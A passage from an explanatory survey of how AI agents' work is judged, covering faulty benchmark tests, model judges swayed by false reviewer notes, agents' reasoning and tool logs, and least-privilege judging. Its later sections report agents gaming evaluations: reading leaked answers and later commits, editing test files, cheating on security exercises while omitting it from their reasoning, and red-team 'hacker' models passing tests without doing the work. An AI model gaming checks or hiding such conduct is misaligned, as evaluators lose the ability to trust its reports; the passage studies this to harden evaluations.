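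In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description did not. One task is to change a program that draws diagrams of code so that the diagrams show the type of each value. The maintainers' solution included a new function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name, so an agent that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before the tests run. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description left out. For instance, the maintainers of a mathematics library fixed three faults in one change, and the tests cover all three, but the task describes only one.

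Passing such a task is also weak evidence of skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, its chain of thought shows that it recalled a parameter from the project's release notes. The tests required this parameter, but it was missing from the task description. Tests like these favour an agent that has seen the solution over one that works it out.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another set, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated these, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken tasks (27.4%). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. The LessWrong forum post *swe bench pro is even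 worse* describes a separate audit of the whole set, which put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24%. That range is lower partly because OpenAI also counted tasks that were too easy to pass.

Some tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete solution can pass. The engineers judged this the main fault in 9.4% of the set, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. The pass rate of frontier models on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model cannot reach 80.3% without passing at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests would explain some of those passes, and lucky guesses or memory might explain others.

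### Errors in expert mathematics

Even mathematics problems with a single answer can contain errors. FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. The agent submits a short program that returns its answer. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released a new version in June, after a human review. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

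Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical. All models' scores rose after the correction, but their ranking stayed similar, much as in the table above. Strong agents had already exposed some of the faults. While testing GPT-5.2 Pro on the hardest problems, Epoch found issues with two of them and acknowledged in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* that the model should have received credit for solving both.

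Experts gave these benchmarks more attention than most companies could give their own reference answers. The benchmarks' history suggests rechecking the reference whenever a strong agent keeps failing the same task, and this takes fairly little work. In OpenAI's first audit, more than half of the tasks chosen in roughly this way were faulty.

### Right answers that do not resemble the reference

In the diagram task, the maintainers' solution was correct, but the judge erred because the tests accepted only that solution, though others were also correct. A model judge could in principle recognise a different solution as equally good, which a test script cannot do, but it may also penalise a solution just for differing from the reference.

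*Beyond Case Law* (2026) gives an example from questions about Korean statutes. It reports that the judge agreed with human evaluators 88.3% of the time and had a false rejection rate of 10.8%. Most false rejections occurred when the official answer was short. The judge treated that answer as complete and penalised candidates that gave more specific details. It also wrongly passed generic answers that left out a necessary name, such as that of the ministry responsible.

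Sometimes the question itself has more than one reading. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) checked 30 verdicts by a judge that compared each answer with one reference, and found one error. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", which could refer to the characters' names or to the actors in the film. The agent correctly explained that the boy and girl have no names. This did not match the reference, but the judge ignored the reference and accepted the answer. The paper counts this as an error, though it concedes that the agent was hard to fault.

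### Can the judge's own knowledge protect the agent?

A judge that knows the right answer might refuse to follow a wrong reference. To find out how often this happens, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, took questions from four sets and replaced each reference answer with a wrong one. If the answer was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, the replacement might be another goalkeeper or a random person. The researchers then gave 13 judges one candidate answer that agreed with the original reference and one that agreed with the replacement. The judges' task was to apply whichever reference they received, so a verdict counted as accurate if it followed that reference, even when the reference was false.

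These are some of the accuracies, in percent, with random replacements:

| Judge | Science questions, original reference | Science questions, replaced reference | Questions about changing facts, original reference | Questions about changing facts, replaced reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 96.5 | 70.3 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 97.1 | 64.3 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 98.1 | 69.7 |
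| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0 | 85.2 | 97.7 | 93.9 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 97.6 | 95.1 |

A judge that rejected every candidate would score 50%, so Llama's 36.2% on science questions means it accepted at least 28% of the candidates that contradicted the replacement reference. When the researchers used a judge's own wrong answer as the replacement, the judge's accuracy hardly changed. The judges could therefore do the task, but were less likely to follow a reference that conflicted with their own answers.

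This resistance helps when the judge is right and the reference is wrong. But a reference is most useful on questions the judge would get wrong itself, and on those questions the resistance makes it reject right answers. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) reports the same harm when a judge uses its own wrong answer as the reference.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the problem persists as models become more capable, but their results for GPT-5 don't fit this well. Its accuracy never fell by more than 2.8 points on any set, and the reasoning version of Qwen was much steadier than the ordinary one. If stronger judges follow their references this closely, designers get the full effect of any reference they supply, including the harm from a faulty one.

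### A false note from an earlier reviewer

A judge with tools can gather its own evidence, so it should depend less on what others tell it. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested this with four judges that could read the agent's full execution trace, run code, query databases and inspect files. The agents' tasks came from five datasets and involved arranging files, working on databases, researching questions on the web, working at a command line and fixing the bugs in SWE-bench Verified. The datasets' own checks determined whether each agent had really succeeded.

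Each judge first assessed each piece of work three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then added one sentence contradicting that verdict to the judge's instructions and repeated the process. If the judge had found that the agent succeeded, the researchers told it, without giving evidence, that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and was confident that it left some requirements unmet.

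| Judge | Accuracy without a note | Correct verdicts overturned (average of the datasets) | Accuracy if only correct verdicts are contradicted | Accuracy if all verdicts are contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 40% | 47.0% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 17% | 66.8% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 39% | 54.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 27% | 50.5% | 62.8% |

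The judge that was most accurate without a note was the least accurate when false notes contradicted its correct verdicts. Results also varied widely between datasets. Qwen3 reversed 36 of its 47 correct verdicts on database tasks, while Sonnet reversed only 10 of 393 on SWE-bench Verified. Sonnet had also been the agent on that dataset, so a preference for its own work may have led it to reverse fewer verdicts. Even a note in which the reviewer admitted to only skimming the work overturned 11% of correct verdicts on average, compared with 31% for a note from the confident expert. (The paper refers to Opus 4.6 in two places, but its set-up, tables and settings all show that the Opus judge was version 4.7.)

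In one task, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. Without the note, the judge counted the rows, checked the required fields, found everything in order and passed the work. With the note, it made the same checks and described the evidence of success as strong, but then wrote, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."

Brown and colleagues use "over-trust" for cases where the judge reaches the right conclusion and then abandons it. A panel of three models compared each judge's reasoning with and without the note and classified 75% of Opus's harmful reversals and 67% of Sonnet's as over-trust. The other judges' failures were more mixed. Sometimes a judge invented a reason, which the researchers call hallucination. One judge confirmed that an agent had sorted nine files correctly, then failed the work on the unfounded theory that the agent had used a backup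 copy of the folder. In cases of under-investigation, the judge stopped looking too soon. One agent was supposed to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but made up a table of 12 and analysed that instead. The judge without a note queried the real tables and rated the work 25% complete. The judge with a note claiming success never queried them and rated the work 95% complete.

Three people also classified 97 of the reversals without seeing the panel's labels. By majority, they attributed 73% to over-trust, 18% to under-investigation and 9% to hallucination. The panel had found hallucination almost three times as often, so it probably overestimated how often judges invent reasons.

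Asking the judge to investigate further may not help. The two Claude judges reversed correct verdicts more often when they took more steps, though the correlation was weak (about 0.2). The researchers did not control the number of steps, and difficult cases may both require more steps and make a judge more likely to doubt a correct verdict. The two open-weight judges reversed correct verdicts less often when they took more steps.

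### How the wording and source affect the judge

To find out why the note had an effect, the researchers showed Sonnet failed work and asked which of seven or nine types of error it contained. They measured how often Sonnet marked an error type when a note suggested it, counting only the types it had not marked without a note.

| Version of the note | Share of remaining error types newly marked |
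|---|---|
| From a domain expert | 80% |
| From an unnamed source | 62% |
| From an automated checker | 54% |
| From an earlier AI judge | 38% |
| "Definitely" | 62% |
| "Likely" | 41% |
| "Possibly" | 22% |

A note that stated the errors as fact had an effect of 46 to 65%, depending on its grammar, while a request for Sonnet to check for them had an effect of 22 to 24%. The strongest note had an effect of 77% in the judge's main instructions but 43% as a message at the end of the agent's trace. Nobody had established which errors were really present, so these figures measure how much the note influenced the judge, not how often it misled the judge.

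On four of the five datasets, false claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false claims of success. On the web research tasks, for example, the rates were 53% and 14%. SWE-bench Verified was the exception, at 21% and 36%. The researchers suggest that the models may have seen that benchmark in training, or that passing tests in the agent's trace are strong evidence against a false claim of failure. OpenAI's audit suggests another possible reason. When a faulty test fails correct work, a note claiming success may move the judge to the right verdict, but the study would count the change as harm.

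### Should the judge see earlier verdicts at all?

Brown and colleagues tried four ways of protecting Sonnet. The table shows how often contradicting notes overturned its correct verdicts and how often they corrected its wrong ones.

| Protection | Right verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| An instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% |
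| A longer guide to judging from evidence | 8% | 13% |
| A requirement to cite evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
| A second call that overturns failing verdicts without evidence | 16% | 29% |

The researchers wrote the two most effective protections knowing what kind of note they were defending against, so these protections would probably work less well against an unfamiliar kind. The researchers also object that the protections remove more of the notes' benefit than of their harm. This is true in percentage points, but the judge has more right verdicts to lose than wrong ones to correct. If 75 of 100 verdicts were right, contradicting notes would spoil 13.5 of those and correct 7.5 of the wrong ones without any protection. With the simple instruction, they would spoil 3.75 and correct 3, so the net loss would fall from 6 verdicts to 0.75.

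The paper concludes that designers should teach judges to weigh earlier verdicts against evidence instead of hiding those verdicts. In about a third of the helpful reversals, the note led the judge to make a decisive new check. In one case, an agent claimed that a film was on a director's published list of favourites, and the website blocked both judges from viewing the list. The judge without a note assumed that the claim was plausible. The judge with a note found an archived copy and saw that the film was not on the list.

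Whether the notes help overall depends on how reliable the reviewer is. Out of 979 verdicts, contradicting notes made Opus abandon 287 right ones and correct 150 wrong ones. If a reviewer is right with probability r whether or not the judge is, and notes that agree with the judge change nothing, the notes would correct about 150r verdicts and spoil about 287(1 − r). They would then help if r is above 287/437, or about 66%. For Sonnet, the threshold is about 49%. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time would raise Opus's accuracy to about 87%, which is still below the 90% from using the reviewer's verdicts alone.

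So there is a good case for showing the judge earlier verdicts when the designer has measured the reviewer's accuracy, but a weak one when the note comes from an untested source, such as a quick first check. None of the four protections made the judge weigh notes well. Until one does, a designer can pass on the reviewer's concern without the verdict by asking the judge to check a particular requirement. The designer could also have the judge record its verdict and evidence before it sees the note, and send any disagreement to a person, though the study did not test this.

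## Should the judge read the agent's reasoning and logs?

An agent's own account of its work may be wrong, and it can then mislead a judge much as a reviewer's false note can. But it is often the only record of what the agent did. Some failures don't show in the finished work, so a judge that sees neither the chain of thought nor the execution trace will miss them.

### Failures that leave no mark on the reply

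In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated customer-support desk to measure what a judge misses when it reads only the agent's reply. The desk's rules require the agent to look up the order, read the refund policy and confirm that the customer is eligible before issuing a refund. The payment tool will issue a refund without this check, as a real one might. Mohammadi wrote a script that always follows the rules, then made 300 faulty runs, each by changing one step in a correct run. In 200 of these, the reply to the customer stayed the same. For example, the agent might refund the right amount without checking eligibility.

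A 14-billion-parameter judge that read only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these hidden faults, depending on the type. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often, because the text it received was the same in both cases, so its flags did not separate faulty runs from correct ones. When Mohammadi gave the same model the full trace and told it to check each step, it flagged all 200 hidden faults and none of the 100 correct runs.

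The simple set-up made the hidden faults easier to catch. The correct script has only six steps, and in 75 of the hidden faults the reply still stated the authorised refund after the agent had paid a different sum, which gave the judge a second clue. Even with the trace, the judge caught only nine of 50 other faults, in which the agent's reply contained an invented promise. An 8-billion-parameter judge with the same trace wrongly flagged every correct run.

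Real agents also break rules on the way to a correct result. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) studied three agents on τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail customer-service tasks. They used GPT-5 to check each transcript against the company's policy, and it flagged at least one violation in 27% to 78% of the runs that the benchmark had counted as successes. These figures depend on GPT-5's judgment and include failures to answer a customer's question as well as breaches of policy.

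Some violations matter little. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports violations in 48 of the 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect score, but one of its rules forbids the agent from writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. The agent broke that rule in 128 of 140 runs. The paper is therefore better evidence that outcome scores miss violations than that most successful runs are unsafe.

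Hiding parts of the record can also make a judge fail on cases it would otherwise get right. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) took records of agents' work from four benchmarks and hid parts of them from seven judges. Of the verdicts that were right with the full record, 31% were no longer right when the researchers merged several operations into one or showed only the result of a helper agent's work, and 20% were no longer right when they removed earlier history. Restoring the missing steps corrected 85.5% of these verdicts but spoiled 5.2% of those that had stayed right.

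"Failed" verdicts here include cases where the judge declined to give one. Judges that gave only a verdict tended to get it wrong, while those that had to cite evidence first declined more often. Declining seems reasonable when the evidence is missing, so the 31% overstates how often hiding steps leads a judge to a wrong verdict.

### The grader in Claude Managed Agents

Anthropic withholds the agent's reasoning from the judge in its commercial loop, which produced the research brief on car charging. The loop is a feature called outcomes in Claude Managed Agents, a service that runs agents for developers. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced the feature in May. Each time the agent finishes a version, the service starts a new judge, which Anthropic calls a grader, in a separate context that begins with only the rubric and the finished work. The loop ends when the work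 passes, the rubric doesn't fit the work, someone interrupts it, or the rounds run out (3 by default, and at most 20).

According to the announcement, the grader has a separate context "so it isn't influenced by the agent's reasoning". The manual gives a similar reason but refers to the agent's implementation choices. Nowicki and Bhat add that the writer can't talk the grader into anything. This is a little too strong, because the agent writes the document that the grader reads, and a confident document can also persuade.

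They partly recognise this in their advice. They warn that a grader approves everything by default if the rubric allows it to skim, so their rubric requires it to open every cited page and search for the exact quotation.

Anthropic reports that its outcomes feature raised task success by up to 10 points over an ordinary prompting loop in its own tests. The comparison covers the whole feature, including the rubric and the revisions, so it can't show how much hiding the agent's reasoning from the judge contributed.

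### Does the reasoning persuade the judge?

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, tested the effect of the reasoning directly. They showed judges a question and an answer, with or without the agent's chain of thought, and asked the judges whether they were certain the answer was correct. The table shows false acceptance rates for 500 factual questions, converted from the paper's figures, which give wrong acceptances as a share of all answers.

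| Judge | Qwen3-8B's answers, without reasoning | Qwen3-8B's answers, with reasoning | DeepSeek-V3.1's answers, without reasoning | DeepSeek-V3.1's answers, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 23% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 17% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 18% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 12% | 63% |

The small agent's reasoning misled the small judge but made two of the stronger judges more critical. The reasoning of DeepSeek, the stronger agent, misled all of them, perhaps because it was more plausible. That would fit the evidence that better agents make errors that are harder to find within a chain of reasoning.

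Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can partly use reasoning as evidence. Their results for Claude on Qwen3-8B's answers support this less than they seem to. Claude's accuracy rose from 76% to 84% when it saw the reasoning, but 77% of the answers were wrong, so any judge that became stricter would have gained accuracy. Claude's false rejection rate also rose, from 9% to 44%. On J, which weights the false acceptance and false rejection rates equally, Claude fell from 0.62 to 0.48, while DeepSeek-V3.1 improved slightly, from 0.46 to 0.52.

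The reasoning can still contain useful information. Asked when Toyota first came to the United States, Qwen3-8B answered 1958 after rejecting 1957, the reference answer, in its reasoning. A judge given only "1958" would have no sign that the agent had also considered 1957.

But the judges also responded to features of the text that were irrelevant to the answer. The researchers added four true, irrelevant sentences to the start of each chain, such as one saying that the Earth orbits the Sun in 365 days. The answers stayed the same, and 44.8% of them were right. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's fell from 24.4% to 1.0%. Putting the same sentences at the end instead lowered GPT-4o's rate only to 39.2%.

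In mathematics, five of the six judges became less accurate when they saw the reasoning, even though mathematical steps can be checked. The test set had equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. The judges had to answer without reasoning first, which probably made them easier to sway. A current judge that works through the steps before answering may do better.

Other studies found the same weakness in judges of agents that use tools. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that confident claims of completion mislead judges regardless of the actual outcome. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that changing web agents' written reasoning, but not their actions or observations, led judges to accept many failed runs.

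### An argument written for the judge

A designer can also hide the chain of thought and have the agent write a separate argument that the judge can question. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, May 2026) tests this approach, borrowing the idea of an interactive proof and using models in both roles. The agent answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five claims that the judge can check separately, plus a short paragraph of reasoning. The judge has its own conversation history and sees only this argument. It can accept the answer, reject it, or challenge the weakest claim. After a challenge, the agent defends the claim and may change its answer. The system reports an answer only if the judge accepts it and the agent has never changed it.

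The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent on 198 graduate-level science questions. In most versions, the judge was the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. They also tried a single call in which Sonnet wrote both sides of the exchange. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Who judges Sonnet's answers | Answers reported | Reported answers that are right | Wrong answers reported | Right answers withheld |
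|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, in the same call | 63% | 83.9% | 48% | 33% |
| Haiku, with a separate history | 77% | 84.2% | 52% | 16% |
| Haiku, required to challenge first | 65% | 89.9% | 33% | 27% |

The single call had to include at least one challenge, because without that rule Sonnet always accepted its own argument. The fairest comparison is therefore with the version of Haiku that also had to challenge first. The share of wrong answers that were reported was 48% with the single call (about 20 of 42) and 33% with separate roles (about 13 of 40), a difference that chance could explain. The judge's model also changed, so the experiment gives some support to separate roles but can't show what separate histories contribute on their own.

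The researchers never tested the same judge with and without the chain of thought. A simpler method, with no judge, did about as well: they asked Sonnet each question eight times and kept only unanimous answers. This let through about 36% of the wrong answers and withheld 21% of the right ones.

A written argument also doesn't help if the judge knows too little to question it. On a harder exam covering many academic subjects, only 15.2% of the Sonnet answers that Haiku accepted unchanged were right, compared with 22.3% of the others. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged answers to questions it partly understood and accepted answers it couldn't assess. With a stronger pair, GPT-5.5 judged by Gemini 3.1 Pro, 59.0% of the accepted answers were right, compared with 31.0% of the others.

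### What a tool log does to a judge's reading of a video

A log entry can be true and still not establish what the judge needs to know, even though a log may seem more trustworthy than an argument because software records the tool calls. If a video generator returns "success", it has produced a file, but the video may not show what the user asked for.

Xu (2026), in *Don't Read the Log*, measured how much such log entries affect verdicts about what a video shows. The test used computer-generated clips in which a person was meant to do two things in turn, such as pick up a red mug and then drink from it. Xu kept 109 clips, 50 in which the second action happened and 59 in which it visibly did not. In one of the 59, for example, the person might only hold the mug and look out of the window. Each judge received 16 frames and decided whether the second action took place. Xu changed only the text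 that accompanied the frames.

| Judge | Failed clips accepted, no text | Failed clips accepted, log reports success | Same log, judge told to ignore text | Correct clips accepted, no text | Correct clips accepted, log contradicts them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17% | 78% | 63% | 96% | 62% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 19% | 90% | 54% | 96% | 8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7% | 83% | 41% | 82% | 0% |
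| GPT-5.4-mini | 12% | 14% | 12% | 98% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 9% | 6% | 88% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 88% | 88% |

The log shifted the three open-weight judges' verdicts in both directions. Telling the judges that logs, plans and narration were not evidence reduced false acceptance, but it remained at least three times as high as with no text. The largest of the three had been fairly resistant to spoken narration and subtitles (17% and 10% false acceptance), but not to the log.

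The closed frontier judges' results hardly changed. Without text, these judges were about as accurate as the open ones, so better visual perception doesn't explain the difference. Xu suggests that it comes from training, which may have taught the open models to treat tool output as authoritative, but the study doesn't test this.

Text still swayed these judges in some cases. When a subtitle claimed that the action had happened, GPT-5.4-mini's false acceptance rate rose from 12% to 27%. In a smaller test, judges decided whether two shots showed the same person in the same clothes. When the log listed a new character for the second shot, Claude Opus 5 rejected 4 of 17 matching pairs that it had accepted before, although the paper describes the model as unmoved.

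The evidence is also limited. The paper has a single author, who labelled the clips by looking at six frames from each, and all the open-weight judges come from the Qwen family. To limit costs, GPT-5.5 was used to judge only 67 clips and Claude Opus 5 only 26. Of those 26, 10 were failures, so Claude's 10% represents one clip. The large effect on the Qwen judges is convincing, but Claude's resistance to false reports of success needs testing on more clips.

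Besides commands, the log in this test also contained check results that listed every event as present, which was false for the failed clips. A judge might reasonably give some weight to a check by another program, but this judge was wrong to let it outweigh the frames.

### Why uncertain cases move most

Xu explains the pattern with a simple model. Let ℓ be the judge's evidence from the frames, measured in log-odds, so that 0 means an even chance of acceptance and negative values favour rejection. The judge accepts with probability σ(ℓ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−ℓ)). If the text adds a fixed amount w to ℓ, the probability changes by σ(ℓ + w) − σ(ℓ).

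With w = 4, a judge that mildly favours rejection (ℓ = −2) would accept 12% of the time without the text and 88% with it, an increase of 76 percentage points. If the frames are decisive (ℓ = −6), the text raises acceptance by only 12 points, from 0.2% to 12%. The text has its greatest effect at ℓ = −w/2, where it moves the probability of acceptance from below 50% to equally far above it.

A value near 4 is realistic for these judges. If every failed clip gave a judge the same visual evidence, the shifts in the table would correspond to w of about 2.9 for the 7B judge, 3.6 for the 8B and 4.2 for the 32B. The evidence is least clear when an agent almost finishes the work, so a judge that filters such work will often be in the range where the log matters most.

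Xu also tested the judges on real videos of people doing everyday actions, where the frames were clearer. As the model predicts, a supporting log had much less effect, raising the two Qwen3 judges' false acceptance by only 5 to 7 points. This may be partly because the log lacked the entry reporting that all events were present. The model fits less well when the log named a different action. Such a log reduced acceptance of correct clips from 80–89% to 10–21%, even though the frames should have been decisive there too.

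### An honest agent in a repair loop

The log can do harm even when the agent doesn't mislead the judge. Xu simulated a repair loop that started with 36 failed clips. The log at this point contained only the request, the plan and an entry recording that the generator had succeeded, with no claim that the clip had been checked. If the judge rejected a clip, the agent could replace it with a new one, add narration or run another check, for up to four rounds. The language model that chose the action picked a new clip every time, which was the honest way to fix the problem.

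With the 8B judge, the loop finished with a judge pass rate of 1.00, but only 0.28 of the final clips passed the human labels. The judge had accepted 26 of the 36 failures on first review, so the agent never tried to repair them. If a judge immediately accepts a share α₀ of failures, the share of failures that gets fixed can't exceed 1 − α₀, however good the repair strategy is. Here that limit is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28.

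The table shows the results when the agent always makes a new clip. The cost counts each new clip as 1.

| Judge | What it sees besides the frames | Failures accepted at first sight | Final judge pass rate | Final human pass rate | Cost per clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Plan and log | 72% | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| 8B | Nothing | 14% | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.11 |
| 32B | Plan and log | 25% | 0.97 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
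| 32B | Plan, log and the 8B judge's verdict | 69% | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 32B | Nothing | 8% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 1.53 |

The larger judge gave much less weight to the plain log, but it usually followed another model's verdict. To imitate systems that run a lightweight check first and a stronger one at the end, Xu wrote the 8B judge's verdict into the log. The 32B judge then accepted 69% of the failures. If it wrongly accepts 8% of failures on its own, and accepts the rest with probability p whenever the smaller judge has passed the clip, which happens 72% of the time, then 0.08 + p × 0.92 × 0.72 = 0.69 and p ≈ 0.92. The stronger judge therefore followed the weaker one's mistaken approval about 92% of the time, so using a better final judge brought almost no benefit.

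### Least-privilege judging

Xu's remedy is **least-privilege judging**, in which the judge sees only the evidence that can establish the requirement it is checking. The name comes from computer security, where each program gets only the access it needs. Whoever writes a requirement also labels it with a type of evidence. A requirement about what the video shows goes to a judge that sees only the frames, and a requirement about how the agent worked goes to a judge that sees only the trace. A program also finds and blurs any text within the frames.

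This restored the final human pass rate to 0.86 with the 8B judge and 0.92 with the 32B judge. Blurring false subtitles reduced the 8B judge's false acceptance rate from 50% to 14%, the same as with no subtitles. With the 8B judge, the number of new clips per request tripled, from 0.36 to 1.11, because the system now replaced failed clips instead of accepting them. With the 32B judge, it rose by about half.

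Removing the video frames did little to lower the judge's scores on questions about the agent's process. Xu tested four such questions, including whether the agent wrote a plan before generating the video and whether any tool call returned an error. With only the trace, the 8B judge scored 100% on three questions and 89% on the one about the plan. With both the trace and the frames, it scored 93% on the plan question, a difference of about three clips in 70.

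Xu calls the method a guarantee that works for any judge. It does ensure that text left out of the prompt can't affect the verdict, which an instruction to ignore the text can't do. But the verdict can still be wrong, and the 8B judge still accepted 14% of failures. The result also depends on how each requirement is labeled. Xu proposes that the agent's planner could assign the labels when dividing up the request, but a planner that mislabels "the woman drinks from the mug" as a process requirement would direct the judge to the log. A person or a fixed rule should probably set the labels for important requirements.

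Withholding evidence in this way is compatible with what Sheshanarayana and Goli found, because they hid steps that the judge needed for its verdict, while Xu removed text that was irrelevant to the requirement. In practice, it is hard to tell before the judge starts which text it will need.

### Requirements about the result and requirements about the process

A requirement about the result concerns the work as it stands at the end, whatever the agent did to produce it. A requirement about the process concerns what the agent did, even if the result is perfect. Most real tasks contain both. In the refund example, a designer could divide them like this:

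| Requirement | About | What the judge needs |
|---|---|---|
| The customer received the right amount | Result | The payment record and the refund policy |
| The reply states the amount correctly | Result | The reply and the payment record |
| The agent checked eligibility before paying | Process | The recorded tool calls, in order |
| The agent opened no other customer's account | Process | The complete record of tool calls |

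The final state is usually better evidence of an agent's results than the trace. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a program that read the application's state agreed with human judges on 113 of 120 tasks in ordinary desktop software, while a model that used the agent's trace and screenshots agreed on 95. Many of the agent's mistakes were too small to see easily in a screenshot, such as typing two entries into one spreadsheet cell instead of two.

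To assess how the agent did the task, the judge needs the trace, preferably one that software recorded without summarising. Within that trace, the record of a tool call is better evidence than the agent's description of it. The agent may write "I have confirmed that the customer is eligible", but the recorded call to the eligibility tool and its reply show whether the agent made the check.

The judge doesn't need the agent's chain of thought to check any of the requirements in the table. When a user asks for a mathematical proof, the written steps may themselves be the result, so the judge has reason to check the submitted proof, but not the agent's private working. The chain of thought can still help someone find out why an agent failed, or suggest what to check, as with the two dates for Toyota. A judge could use it only to decide what to check and base the verdict on the evidence it then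 finds, much as MirageCheck used a second answer only to decide what to look for. None of these studies tested using the chain of thought this way. Using it in a training reward is a separate problem, because training can change what the agent writes there.

For the research brief on car charging, the agent's instructions were to cite only pages it had fetched and read. The grader, which did not have the trace, could open each page and confirm that the quotation was there, which is enough for a reader who wants accurate citations. But the grader could not tell whether the agent had read the page, because only the trace records that.

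## How does the agent come to know what the judge knows?

The judge's privileged information can lose much of its value once the agent has it too, even if the judge never makes a mistake. The agent can get this information from files on the machine where it works, from the web, from its training data, or from the judge's feedback. The designer can also reveal it by putting the judge's criteria in the agent's prompt.

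### Files on the agent's machine

*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, 2025) describes what the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, found when it searched the logs of its own tests. In one set of security exercises, the agent has to find a secret string, and someone had accidentally left one in a configuration file that agents could open. In SWE-bench Verified, a project's version history can contain later changes, including the one that fixed the reported problem. CAISI found Claude Opus 4 reading later changes, though never the fix for its own task.

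This kind of leak shows up in the execution trace when the agent opens a file that the work doesn't require and then submits an answer it hasn't worked out. The agent's own account is less useful. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five recent models on security exercises, and all of them attempted to cheat, according to the news site CyberScoop. They did not reliably admit it when asked, and often left it out of their chain of thought. CAISI uses a model to search the full logs because people cannot read them all, and it warns that spot checks may miss rare events. Its staff then confirmed each successful case that it reported.

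The designer can prevent this by removing the answers before the agent starts and keeping the tests on a separate machine. Several models edited the test files in SWE-bench Verified. The edits never helped them because the scoring program restores the original files before running them, but restoring the files doesn't stop an agent from reading them.

### An audit of 1,968 tasks

An agent may not need to see the tests to find a way past them. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave three frontier models 1,968 command-line tasks from five collections and told them to pass the tests without doing the work. The models had the task descriptions but not the test code. They succeeded on 323 tasks (16%), including 13 of the 89 in the widely used Terminal Bench 2.0. A model judge separated these shortcuts from real solutions, and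 the researchers found no false alarms among the first 49 affected tasks. Because the models were told to look for shortcuts, the 16% is the share of tasks with a weakness, not how often an agent would exploit one.

The researchers then had three models repair the tests in a loop:

1. A "hacker" tries to pass without solving the task. If it fails three times in a row, the loop ends.
2. A "fixer" changes the tests so that they reject the shortcut the hacker found.
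3. A "solver" attempts the task honestly. If the new tests reject its work, the system undoes the change.

The hacker can read the test code, which is hidden from the agents that later face the tests. This lets even a fairly weak hacker find weaknesses that a stronger agent would have to guess. Tasks that use the same test software also share fixes. Gemini 3 Flash served as both the hacker and the fixer, and the researchers tested the results against the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro.

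| Share of attempts that pass | KernelBench, before | KernelBench, after | Terminal Bench, before | Terminal Bench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts already known to the public | 62% | 0% | 50% | 39% |
| Shortcuts Gemini 3.1 Pro found itself | 76% | 0% | 39% | 17% |
| Honest attempts | 98% | 98% | 76% | 65% |

KernelBench tasks involve writing fast programs for graphics chips. They all share one set of test software, so the researchers measured the results on a single task. Both of the loop's advantages, letting the hacker read the test code and sharing fixes between tasks, mattered there. With neither, 52% of the known shortcuts still worked. With only one, 6% or less did.

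The repaired tests accepted 98% of honest attempts only after an extra step. To save computation on KernelBench, the researchers had replaced the solver with one stored solution. That solution did not use the method shown in the task's instructions, so it kept passing even as the fixer's changes blocked that method, and the final tests rejected every honest attempt. The researchers then showed the fixer some of the honest solutions its tests had rejected. It relaxed the rules responsible, and the tests still rejected the shortcuts.

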